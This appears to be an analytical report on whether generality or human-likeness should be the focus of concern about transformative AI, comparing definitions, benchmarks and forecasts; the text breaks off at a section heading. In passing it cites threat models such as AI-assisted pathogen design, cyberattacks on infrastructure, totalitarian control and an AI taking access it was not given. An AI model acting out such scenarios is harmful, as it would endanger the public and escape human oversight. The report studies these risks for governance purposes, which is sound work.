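# Whether General or Human-Like AI Should Be the Focus of Concern About Transformative AI

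## The question and its terms

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society on a scale comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. No AI has done this yet. Public discussion of the prospect mostly uses two other terms, "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) and "human-level AI". *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) observes that such terms imply that concern should focus mainly on systems that are human-like or sufficiently general in their capabilities. The paper questions this, arguing that AI could have very large effects on society without reaching human-level cognitive abilities, and that overly narrow assumptions about the future are especially dangerous when the effects may be irreversible.

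The wording matters in practice because anyone who wants to watch for transformative AI, or to restrain it, must choose a property to recognise it by. One candidate is generality, the range of tasks a system can do or learn to do. Another is human-likeness, a looser idea that may refer to performance, inner workings or outward behaviour. A machine can resemble people in one of these respects without the others. Some authors would rather watch for a single powerful ability, such as doing scientific research, or for autonomy, the degree to which a system pursues a goal through many steps without human direction. "Capability", a recurring word in the debate, means what a system can do when asked, not what its owners allow it to do.

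### Terms that measure machines against people

AGI usually denotes a system that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, but some definitions demand more than others. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that surpass humans at most economically valuable work. 吴 (2026), in the Chinese essay *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("What would count as AGI really arriving?"), identifies three conditions in that definition (a broad range of work, better-than-human performance and a high degree of autonomy) and notes that it does not require consciousness, emotion or human-style thinking. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University use a much less demanding definition. They argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived because language models could by then do things they had not been directly trained to do.

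A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next word in a passage. Doing this well takes grammar and considerable knowledge of the world, and people can make an open-ended range of requests of the resulting model. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that generality and level of ability are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

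A benchmark measures such models with a fixed set of test tasks and a scoring rule. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations performed to train a model, and lawmakers often use it as a stand-in for capability.

Human-level AI performs at least as well as people, on all tasks or on a stated set of them. According to Our World in Data's *Artificial intelligence is transforming our world*, researchers typically set the bar at 90% or 99% of the economically relevant tasks that humans do, and some set it lower, at the tasks a person could do remotely on a computer. Expert surveys often ask instead about "high-level machine intelligence", which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes as systems that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Press coverage tends to ignore these distinctions. Tom's Guide, for example,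 ran a forecast about AGI by Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, under the headline *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Superintelligence is a much higher bar. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word for an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

Human ability is a familiar standard for judging AI, but machines have different strengths and weaknesses from people. Computers already have far greater memory and speed, so a system that matched people in its weakest field would far exceed them in others. Our World in Data therefore expects even the first "human-level" AI to be quite superhuman in many ways. Researchers call a system's ability uneven or "jagged" when it is far above human level on some tasks and below it on others that seem no harder. According to figures that 吴 collects, GPT-6 Astra,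 which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark but 41.4% on a test closer to ordinary office workflows.

The response to Astra also showed that "AGI" has no agreed meaning. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he personally thought "we're there" on AGI, and Jensen Huang, who heads the chip maker NVIDIA, declared that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. ARC Prize, which ran one of the main evaluations, said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. A law or company policy written to take effect "when AGI arrives" would therefore have come into force in 2023 under one definition and in September 2026 under another, and under a third it would not yet be in force.

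### Transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense

Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI by the size of the change it sets off, one "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". He was writing for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation that compared causes by how many people each affects, and how deeply. He thought one should ask whether any given cause could compare with the most significant developments in history, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions were the first that came to his mind. This report uses the term in his sense, except where it names another author's.

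Since that definition leaves a great deal to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed one. A system, or a set of systems, counts if it fits at least one of three descriptions:

- AI that could fulfil all the necessary functions of human scientists, unaided, in developing another technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- AI that could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up the majority of full-time jobs worldwide, or more than half of all wages, or both.
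- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology centred on AI that becomes advanced enough to be itself the main driver of such a transition.

"Unaided" describes what the systems could do, and Karnofsky expected that human scientists might well keep working alongside them, perhaps with faster results. He also granted that neither definition strictly implies the other. An AI might in theory be able to do most of the world's jobs and still, for some reason, fail to bring about a revolution. An observer could in principle check the description about jobs by testing systems against a list of tasks. But the descriptions of AI scientists and of AI-centred technology both refer to a historical transition that must first take place, so they share the short definition's vagueness.

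Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI allowed for systems that lack many human abilities, provided they could bring about major changes in the world. He set aside whether an AI might have human-like consciousness or emotions because the answer did not bear on its impact. An AI might read the scientific literature, generate hypotheses and design experiments, and so speed up technology on the scale of the industrial revolution, while being poor at much else. He wanted the definition to include such systems for two reasons. Their risks and benefits might differ from those of superintelligence and still deserve attention. They also affected his forecast of a 10% or greater chance of transformative AI within twenty years, which rested partly on there being many possible paths, not all of which require copying most functions of the human brain.

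Readers easily underestimate the size of the change he had in mind. Open Philanthropy later reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, perhaps because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" sounds similar but usually means something much smaller. Its note charts six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On these measures, the change after the first industrial revolution was far larger than the changes that accompanied the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars and the so-called second and third industrial revolutions.

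Other authors have since given the term different numerical thresholds. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, counted any AI that replaces humans in at least half of economically useful work, and remarked that the field had no consensus on the threshold. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, whom Our World in Data cites, looked for growth in gross world product of 20% to 30% a year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* mentions a tenfold acceleration of economic growth as a common choice. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), an economics paper, has the strictest definition, a suite of algorithms able to perform every economically valuable task better than humans, and then quotes Karnofsky's sentence as if it meant the same. But requiring "every task" builds generality into the definition, at least for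 the suite as a whole, and so settles by definition the question that Karnofsky had left open.

### Three levels and three measures

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone liked Karnofsky's term but found that people used it for changes of very different size, from new habits in banking to a break in the history of civilisation. They turned to economic history for a finer scale. Much of that literature deals with general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the steam engine. These begin with much room for improvement and eventually become widely used, with many applications and spillover effects. *AI and the Economy* (2026) lists similar criteria (application across industries, continuous improvement, strong complementarities with other innovations) and concludes that AI meets them all. Ben Garfinkel, in work summarised by the research group Convergence Analysis, identifies a smaller class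 of general-purpose technologies, which he calls "revolutionary technologies", that support an especially fundamental change in how an economy produces things, as domesticated crops and the steam engine did.

"General" means something different in "general-purpose technology" than it does in AGI. Electricity is a general-purpose technology because it has so many uses, though it has no intelligence. AI could likewise spread through the whole economy as thousands of specialised programs. The EU's AI Act adds a legal sense with its term "general-purpose AI model", which covers single models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks.

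Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone drew three measures of a change from the historical cases. A change is practically irreversible if no group could undo it, however motivated, knowledgeable or well resourced. Breadth is the number of areas of life the change reaches. Extremity is its magnitude relative to the period in which it happens. A change must be practically irreversible to qualify for any level of their scheme, but irreversibility does not make it important. The QWERTY keyboard layout, patented for typewriters in 1878, is locked in even though it is now thought to be a poor arrangement of keys. The condition also excludes some serious harms, such as racial and gender bias in AI systems, because, they argue, societies have made progress against such bias and can make more.

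AI is *narrowly transformative* if it could lead to practically irreversible change mainly in one domain, such as warfare or education. It is *transformative* if the change could be broad enough to affect most important aspects of life, with a pervasive rise in productivity as a key sign. It is *radically transformative* if the change could also be extreme enough to radically shift the measures of human progress and well-being, or to reverse trends that had seemed irreversible. Only the radical level corresponds to Karnofsky's definition. The middle level has the same name as his concept but requires considerably less change.

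| Case | Practically irreversible? | Breadth | Extremity | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes: the knowledge remains, and it changed how great powers weigh war | Mainly warfare and international relations | Great within that domain | Narrowly transformative |
| Electricity | Yes: removing it now would probably cost a catastrophic number of lives | Almost all aspects of life | No break in long-run measures comparable to the industrial revolution | Transformative, in Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's sense |
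| Industrial revolution | Yes: it began self-sustaining growth that continues today | Almost all aspects of life | A sharp break in output, health and energy use | Radically transformative |
| AI surveillance | Possibly, depending largely on politics | Policing, privacy and state power at first | Unknown | Narrowly transformative, perhaps higher |

Surveillance is hard to classify. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone place it at the lowest level and believe that wider use of existing techniques would be enough to reach it. They also concede that if surveillance produced robust authoritarian rule, the consequences could spread much further than they suggest. Karnofsky similarly said that a leap in surveillance might or might not count as transformative, depending on how it played out. Convergence Analysis goes furthest, listing among its examples a totalitarian state that uses AI to defeat its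 rivals and keep an extremely stable regime. The technology could be the same in all these accounts, and its place on the scale depends on how governments behave.

Breadth in this row refers to the range of an AI's impact, not the range of its abilities. Another of the Convergence examples is a malicious actor who uses advanced AI to develop a virus that kills nearly all humans. The AI's abilities might be confined to one area of biology, while the effect would reach every aspect of life. Narrow AI can therefore be radically transformative, but general AI that people hardly use would not meet even the lowest level of the scale.

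Unlike the other historical cases, the industrial revolution was not a single technology. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone are not quite consistent about whether one technology caused it. They write at one point that there is no clear evidence that any one technology alone has caused change on that scale, and at another that a single critical technology, steam power, appears to have driven the industrial revolution, at least initially. This uncertainty may matter less for AI than it seems. They regard AI as an underlying method that yields a cluster of technologies, such as language processing, computer vision and robotic learning, so a radical transformation could come from one human-level system or from many lesser ones together.

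### Judging potential before the event

When a term refers to a technology's impact, as "transformative" does, nobody can be certain that it applies until the impact has occurred. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, the Institute for Law & AI's review of 69 terms for advanced AI, warns that officials may be able to assess such a designation only in retrospect, once the models have had time to spread through the economy, and that this makes it less suitable for regulation.

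Waiting is a poor option because a change can become all but inevitable long before it is visible. Open Philanthropy suggests that the eventual effect of the industrial revolution may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810, before most of it was felt. AI might reach such a point within decades, even if adoption is slow. Governments also cannot rely on small transformations to precede large ones. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone regard it as an open question whether milder stages would come before radical change.

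Their answer to the problem of hindsight is to define each level by *potential* for impact, since no one can say for certain in advance what a given type of system will bring about. This is reasonable, and the concept would be of little use without it, but potential impact is harder to rank than past impact. A full-scale nuclear war would alter every measure of human well-being, so on a strict reading of "potential" nuclear weapons belong at the radical level. The authors' placement of them reflects what the weapons have done so far. More generally, someone has to estimate an AI system's potential from what is observable today, namely what the system can do, how independently it acts and who has access to it. A definition by impact doesn't specify which of these properties gives warning of the impact.

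Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone gave two examples of technical paths to their middle level: offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to make decisions from large stores of recorded data, and the continued scaling of language models. Both appear in the revision published in the journal *Futures* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2022), which cites work up to 2021. Language models became the main line of development, and by 2023 leading labs were putting a significant share of their resources into scaling, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone deserve only moderate credit for foresight, because they called the two paths examples, not predictions. The outcome also supports their side less than it seems to, because the most striking feature of language models is their generality. The definition of transformative AI does not require generality, but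 the AI most likely to be transformative may still turn out to be general.

### Necessary and sufficient properties

Distinguishing necessary from sufficient properties makes much of the disagreement easier to follow. A property is necessary for transformative AI if no AI could be transformative without it, and sufficient if any AI with it would be transformative. Someone who says "AGI would change everything" is claiming that AGI is sufficient, which doesn't rule out transformative AI that falls short of AGI.

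There is a strong case that human-level ability across the board would be sufficient to make AI transformative. Our World in Data considers it certain that human-level AI would transform the world, since it could take over the work of most people. Karnofsky was more cautious, calling it likely but not certain that anything fitting the usual definitions of AGI or superintelligence would also be transformative. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone acknowledge that some people may doubt whether even human-level AI could match the industrial revolution on its own. They all agree that human-level ability is not necessary, since transformative AI might come before human-level AI, or without human-level AI ever following.

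Generality without a high level of ability does not look sufficient for transformation. If Agüera y Arcas and Norvig are right that AGI arrived by 2023, the world has had general AI for several years without a second industrial revolution. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* holds both that evidence supports calling today's models AGI and that the transformation has not occurred. Defenders of generality can answer that they always meant generality at a high level of ability, or that the effects need more time, but either answer adds a condition beyond generality.

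In a survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, experts treated the breadth of a single system as separate from the amount of work that AI can do. In the summer of 2018, the researchers asked attendees of three AI conferences when AI could do given shares of the tasks that humans are paid to do, and received 164 complete responses. Some questions were about narrow systems working collectively, and others were about a single broadly capable system. For 90% of tasks, the median respondent gave narrow systems a 50% chance of succeeding within 25 years and a single broad system the same chance within 32.5 years. For 99% of tasks, both medians were 50 years. These opinions predate the current generation of language models and have little value now as forecasts. They do suggest that respondents expected a collection of narrow tools to automate most work sooner than one general machine, but to take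 just as long to automate nearly all of it.

A property can be neither necessary nor sufficient for danger and still be worth watching. For example, a large training run may produce a harmless model and a small one may produce a dangerous model, but regulators can still use training compute to decide where to look. The choice of focus therefore cannot depend only on whether a property is necessary or sufficient.

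### Four tests for a focus of concern

The literature has no agreed procedure for comparing the candidates, so this report uses the following four tests of its own, which overlap with existing work. Jonas Schuett, whose criteria the Institute for Law & AI reviews, says a legal definition should be neither overinclusive nor underinclusive, and should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. Others would add that it should be possible to tell before a model is deployed, or even developed, whether the definition covers it.

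A rule for "human-level AI" would miss a dangerous case if a narrow AI system for biology could help someone make a pandemic virus. The Outer Space Treaty of the late 1960s had a similar loophole. It was meant to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space, and it banned them "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a bombardment system that could position nuclear weapons in space without, strictly speaking, putting them in orbit.

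The criterion "better than any human at some task" would cause false alarms because it would cover pocket calculators as well as many dangerous systems.

Whether an AI will be transformative is hard to measure in advance, for the reasons given above, but generality is also hard to measure. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that aims to measure generality, places a system in unfamiliar environments where it must work out the goals and rules without instructions. According to the AGI Society, Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. An official applying an 80% threshold would have to decide which score to use.

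Training compute does well as a criterion that people can act on. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and a legislature can attach legal duties to a specific amount.

The tests can conflict, and a property that is easy to measure and act on may be a poor indicator of danger. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", initially defined by a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second. This criterion was precise, but ordinary computers kept getting faster, and the government had to revise the threshold six times within a decade. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the controls became less effective at keeping computing power from American adversaries, and may have ended up harming national security by holding back the domestic industry.

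## Generality

People who call an AI "general" may mean that it already does many kinds of task well. They may instead mean that it can learn new tasks, however little it can do today, or that an economy finds many uses for it, as in "general-purpose technology". Each sense can apply to a single system or to a collection of systems working side by side. An AI can be general in one sense and narrow in another, so anyone who claims that generality makes AI transformative has to say which sense they mean.

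Skill and the ability to learn are easy to confuse because people have both. The engineer Eric Drexler distinguished them in a talk, *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2018). He observed that people call a child intelligent because the child can learn, and an expert intelligent because the expert can solve hard problems. Machine learning developers can separate skill from learning by training a system and then running the finished product with no further learning.

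How broadly a technology is used across the economy depends on much besides the technology itself. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) note in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that generality in the sense of broad economic use is not enough to change a whole society, because a technology must also meet the other criteria for a general-purpose technology.

### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

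The most ambitious formal definition comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who later became senior researchers at Google DeepMind. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from an informal idea of intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They turn it into a single number:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

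- π is the agent, meaning any rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward. A game, a puzzle or a job can be an environment.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale that never exceeds 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
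- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Every additional bit of complexity halves it.
- E contains all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward stays within the limit.
- Υ(π), the sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

One example is a game in which the environment tosses two coins and rewards the agent for guessing the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If they are heavily biased, a better agent will notice after some rounds and change its guess. The agent does not know in advance which environment it is in, so a high score requires quick learning as well as good performance.

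The formula gives specialized systems low scores. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would earn a high reward in chess but little in any other environment, and chess has a small weight because it is complex. Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue ranks below a very simple program that records which actions have brought rewards and usually repeats the best one. They add that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

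Nobody can calculate the number exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward. The weights are also disputed. They rest on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that principle as a basis for the measure, but welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments.

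The weights also don't depend on what matters to people, which is a more serious problem for anyone looking for dangerous AI. Suppose a system were superhuman at designing viruses and useless at everything else. Like Deep Blue's, its one skill would add almost nothing to its total because it belongs to a very complex environment. An official who ranked systems by Υ would worry more about the simple reward-recording program than about the virus designer.

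### Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency

François Chollet, whose work led to the ARC benchmarks, objected to measuring intelligence by skill at all. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), he argues that developers can "buy" almost any level of skill at a given task, by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying enormous amounts of practice. High skill then reveals little about how the system would cope with something new. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a chosen range of tasks, which he calls its scope. His formula, with words in place of symbols, is:

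Intelligence = the average, over the tasks in the scope, of task value × required skill × Σ [probability of a curriculum × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

Task value is how much the evaluator cares about the task, and required skill is the level that counts as solving it. A curriculum is a course of training that brings the system to that level, and the sum includes all such curricula. Priors are the relevant information built into the system at the start, and experience is the relevant new information it receives in training.

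Generalisation difficulty is a number between 0 and 1. It is the share of a good solution that comes from neither the system's starting knowledge nor the simplest solution to the training examples. Suppose a program sees two labelled numbers, −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). The rule "positive numbers are true" is simple and fits both. If the next number is −0.1 and its label is true, the rule fails, but a program that stored the examples and copied the label of the nearest one would be right. If the simple rule had kept working, the generalisation difficulty would have been zero.

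On a hypothetical task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, a system with priors of 0.1 that needs experience of 0.4 gets a ratio of 1. Another system with the same priors that needs experience of 1.9 gets 0.25. Both solve the task, but the first counts as four times as intelligent on it.

Chollet also denies that anything could be general in an absolute sense. Humans navigate well in two dimensions, less well in three and hardly at all in four, because they evolved for a particular world. He therefore treats generality as a matter of degree within a range of tasks, and recommends the human range as the only one researchers can meaningfully assess. He disagrees here with Legg and Hutter, who wanted a scale that made no reference to people.

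Unlike a list of present skills, his definition captures what a system might do next year with a problem nobody has yet thought to test. But it covers only one part of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a response written as a dialogue, doubts that the whole intuitive notion reduces to efficient learning, and Chollet himself did not claim to have found the only correct definition. The formula relies on Kolmogorov complexity, so researchers cannot compute it exactly either. In practice they use puzzles that require little prior knowledge, but it is hard to know how much relevant experience a model trained on a large part of the internet brings to any puzzle.

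### Two ways to measure breadth of skill

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind took a more practical approach in 2023. They proposed a grid with performance on one side and generality on the other. They defined generality, in words that *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes, as "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold". The performance levels above "Emerging" compare a system with skilled adults:

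| Level | Threshold | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Competent | 50th percentile | No general system as of 2024 |
| Expert | 90th percentile | No general system as of 2024 |
| Virtuoso | 99th percentile | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go (narrow) |
| Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and the chess engine Stockfish (narrow) |

The grid classifies ChatGPT as "Emerging AGI", as the version of the table in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) shows. People can use the grid to discuss weak general systems and strong narrow ones without arguing over a single label. To count as general, a system must also manage metacognitive tasks, such as learning new skills, so the grid uses both senses of generality.

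The grid's main weakness is that it divides performance much more finely than breadth. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised it for treating systems as either narrow or general, and proposed five levels of breadth instead. Measurement is also difficult. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the grid, finds that existing tests do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people.

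Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to provide the missing scale in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in cognitive tasks as a well-educated adult. They score an AI on ten abilities drawn from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research on human test results. Each ability contributes up to 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

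| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

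The scores for each ability are more informative than the total. Neither model could retain what it learned from recent experience, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system that scored 90 points but had no long-term memory would still be badly impaired. They acknowledge that weighting the abilities equally is only one reasonable choice. They also leave out physical skills and say that the score does not directly predict how much work AI will automate.

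The same paper weakens the case for using AGI as a warning sign, because it notes that some dangerous systems could arrive before or after AGI. Its examples are "Pandemic AI", which could engineer and produce new pathogens, and "Cyberwarfare AI", which could carry out complex attacks on critical infrastructure. Dan Hendrycks had gone further seven months earlier in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which argued that policy should follow progress in specific areas, such as expert-level virology, because an AI could threaten national security without qualifying as AGI. It also objected that nobody had specified the AGI threshold. The later definition specifies one, but it may not match the point at which AI becomes dangerous.

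### Three hard cases

Large language models are mediocre at chess without tools, but a model that can search the internet and run code can download a chess engine and beat any human. Whether that model is "superhuman at chess" depends on whether the engine counts as part of the system.

On Chollet's measure, the model would get little credit for the chess itself, since other people built the necessary knowledge into the engine. It might get some credit for working out that an engine would help, finding one and getting it to work, because those skills carry over to other problems. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortion" for a similar substitution, in which developers use a strength or an external tool to make up for a weakness. Their examples are a very long working memory in place of long-term memory and a search engine in place of reliable recall. They argue that such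 workarounds create a brittle illusion of generality.

This is a fair point about the model's own abilities but a poor guide to its effects, since a chess opponent loses whether the model or a downloaded engine chooses the moves. If a model could download software for breaking into computers as easily as it downloads a chess engine, testing it without internet access would underestimate the danger. One advantage of a borrowed skill is that people can remove it by cutting off access.

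By contrast, AlphaFold's economic uses are far broader than its skills. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, considers it superhuman because it predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure more accurately than the most capable scientists. It cannot take up an unrelated task, but its results are useful across much of biology and medicine.

In a third, hypothetical case, companies build a thousand narrow AI services that together can do every existing job. None would rank as general on the DeepMind grid, but their combined economic effect could equal that of a single system that did all the work.

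| Sense of "general" | Language model with chess engine | Protein-structure predictor | A thousand narrow services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth of present skill | Broad, and broader with tools | One task | Every existing job, but only as a set |
| Ability to learn new tasks | Some, partly by finding tools | Very little | None, unless a service can build new services |
| Breadth of economic use | Potentially very wide | Wide within biology and medicine | The whole economy |
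| Where the breadth lies | In a model and its tools | In the uses of its results | In the collection |

The best argument for focusing on generality starts from the fact that the thousand services cover only the jobs that exist when companies build them. An economy in upheaval keeps producing new jobs, so someone or something must create new services to do them.

### The argument from new tasks

Richard Ngo set out the central contrast in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). In what he called the task-based approach, developers optimise an AI for each task it is to perform. He compared this to electricity, a powerful and general technology that people nevertheless had to engineer into each separate use. In the generalisation-based approach, a system can take on new tasks with little or no specific training because it draws on what it learned elsewhere. His example was the early GPT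 models, which learned to predict the next word and could then do other language tasks. The case for generality as the focus of concern can be put in three premises:

1. Work that transforms society includes new tasks for which little training data exists.
2. Only systems that carry learning from one task to another can do such work.
3. These systems will overtake specialised ones.

Ngo supported the first premise with the example of a chief executive's job. The work draws on many kinds of knowledge, and the results of a decision may take years to appear, so nobody could give an AI millions of practice runs at it. The same is true of original research. But the premise does not hold for every route to transformation. Many jobs consist largely of repeated tasks with ample records, and Karnofsky's definition also allowed for a transformation driven by surveillance or autonomous weapons. Even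 in science, AlphaFold solved a famous problem by learning from a large stock of known protein structures.

Human history provides the main support for the second premise. Evolution shaped the human mind in an environment without mathematics or engineering, and people later learned both. This shows that transfer between tasks can produce transformative work, but not that only transfer can. Developers might split an unfamiliar job into familiar parts and assign each to a specialised system, or people might do the small part of the work that requires transfer and leave the rest to narrow tools. The "only" in the premise is therefore too strong, but these alternatives either keep people in the process or require some other way to decide how to split up a new problem. The premise is much more convincing as a claim about transformation without human help.

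Ngo limited the third premise, since he expected the task-based approach to do well where data was plentiful. Chess supports him, as a specialised engine still plays far better than an unaided language model. In many other fields, general systems have become more competitive. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports a "clear trend" from narrow systems such as Deep Blue towards flexible, general ones, and gives OpenAI's o1 as an example of a general model that approached expert performance. The paper comes from Google DeepMind, which builds such models and has a stake in the conclusion, but the direction of the industry is hard to dispute. Chess also suggests a weaker premise that is easier to defend, namely that a general system does not have to surpass specialised ones if it can use them.

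Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, takes the argument from usefulness to danger. She holds that more generally capable entities tend to dominate less generally capable ones, and points to the human effect on other species. Some animals may surpass people in particular mental abilities, but language and technology let humans control the environment and drive other species to extinction. (She also expects the relevant abilities to develop together, which is a separate empirical question.)

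The comparison gives a reason for concern, but it is weak evidence about which property matters. Humans became dominant as groups that pooled their knowledge, not as isolated general minds, and Chollet notes that a group of people is somewhat more general than any one of its members. A collection of specialised AIs might gain a similar advantage. Also, no other species designed humans, tested them or decided what they could access. A capable AI gains power over the world only if people give it access or fail to stop it from taking access.

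### Drexler's comprehensive AI services

Drexler developed the main alternative to a single general machine in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (Drexler, 2019). He proposed viewing AI systems as products of research and development that perform tasks, which he called services. As developers automate more tasks, the services could eventually become comprehensive and reach superhuman quality. In his 2018 talk, he said that "comprehensive" in "comprehensive AI services" plays the role that "general" plays in AGI. Writers on superintelligence had usually imagined a rational agent with its own goals, a view he traced to an idealised model of human decision-makers.

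His model fills the gap in the thousand services by adding one that develops new services. This work consists of several tasks, including interpreting a request, suggesting designs, building and testing a system, and upgrading it after users respond. Together, the services can then meet demands that nobody foresaw, although no single service does everything. Such services could also automate AI research.

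Agents have a place in this model as one kind of product. A self-driving car has to plan and act, so Drexler was willing to call it an agent. A translation system might need to know a great deal about history, chemistry and human motives to translate well, but it only turns one text into another and doesn't have to plan or act. Drexler used this example to distinguish breadth of knowledge from breadth of action. If he is right, a system can have extremely broad knowledge and still pose little danger of acting on its own.

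Drexler also argued that a general agent that continually modified itself would be harder to build than a suite of services and would add no unique value. Companies could test a stable product built for a specific purpose before releasing it. But his report warns that services could also empower malicious people and make dangerous agents easier to develop.

Two audience questions at Drexler's talk exposed weak points in the model. One person asked when increasingly general services become agents. Drexler replied that there is a spectrum with no sharp boundary. This is reasonable, but it means that a service able to interpret any request and direct all the others might differ little from the general agent he considered unnecessary. Another asked whether a system that combined general learning with universal competence would be more competitive. Drexler doubted that the idea was coherent, and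 asked what single reward could train one system in organic chemistry, ancient Greek and the control of tennis-playing robots.

### What happened to the services model

OpenAI published GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report appeared. Over the next few years, a single training objective, next-word prediction, proved able to teach one model a good deal of organic chemistry and ancient Greek, though not physical skills such as tennis. People came to use general language models for many tasks, including translation, which Drexler had given as an example of a specialised service.

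Drexler revisited the report in 2023 and said that language models had diverged far from anything he had anticipated, as he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services. He conceded that these models "significantly (but not decisively)" weakened his argument that a single general system would be needlessly complex. General agents also looked more directly achievable than he had thought, and he now considered their development likely. Yet he maintained that his abstract model fitted reality quite well, because developers adapt one general model to many focused roles and practical products combine models with other tools. He still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful single agents were more valuable or safer than teams of task-focused ones.

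He judged his theory too generously. If a single model that handles translation, programming and medical questions counts as a set of services, almost any commercial AI would confirm the theory. His more specific expectation, that breadth would come mainly from combining specialised systems, was wrong for language and much office work. His doubts about the commercial appeal of general agents were also wrong, since AI companies went on to build and sell them. For example, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o3, released in 2025, to search the web and use tools while reasoning.

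Drexler was closer to the truth about how these products work. A model that looks up facts, runs code and uses a chess engine gets part of its breadth from those tools. His distinction between a model and an agent also still holds, because a company can offer the same model as a translation service or as an agent that acts on a user's behalf.

The outcome strengthens the case for watching general models, particularly their ability to take on unfamiliar tasks, because they are now the usual way to automate a broad range of work. It gives less support to a threshold based on how many tasks one model can do without tools. An inspector using this threshold would overlook abilities that the model gains from its tools, and would have no reason to examine AlphaFold or a large collection of narrow services.

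## Human-likeness

A focus on general models still requires a threshold for how capable a model must be before it causes concern, and the usual threshold is human ability. But calling an AI human-like can mean that it performs tasks as well as people do, that it works internally as a human mind does, or that it talks and acts like a person. A chess engine outperforms people at one task without thinking or talking like them. A companion chatbot may be warm and convincing but poor at almost everything else.

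### Human-level performance

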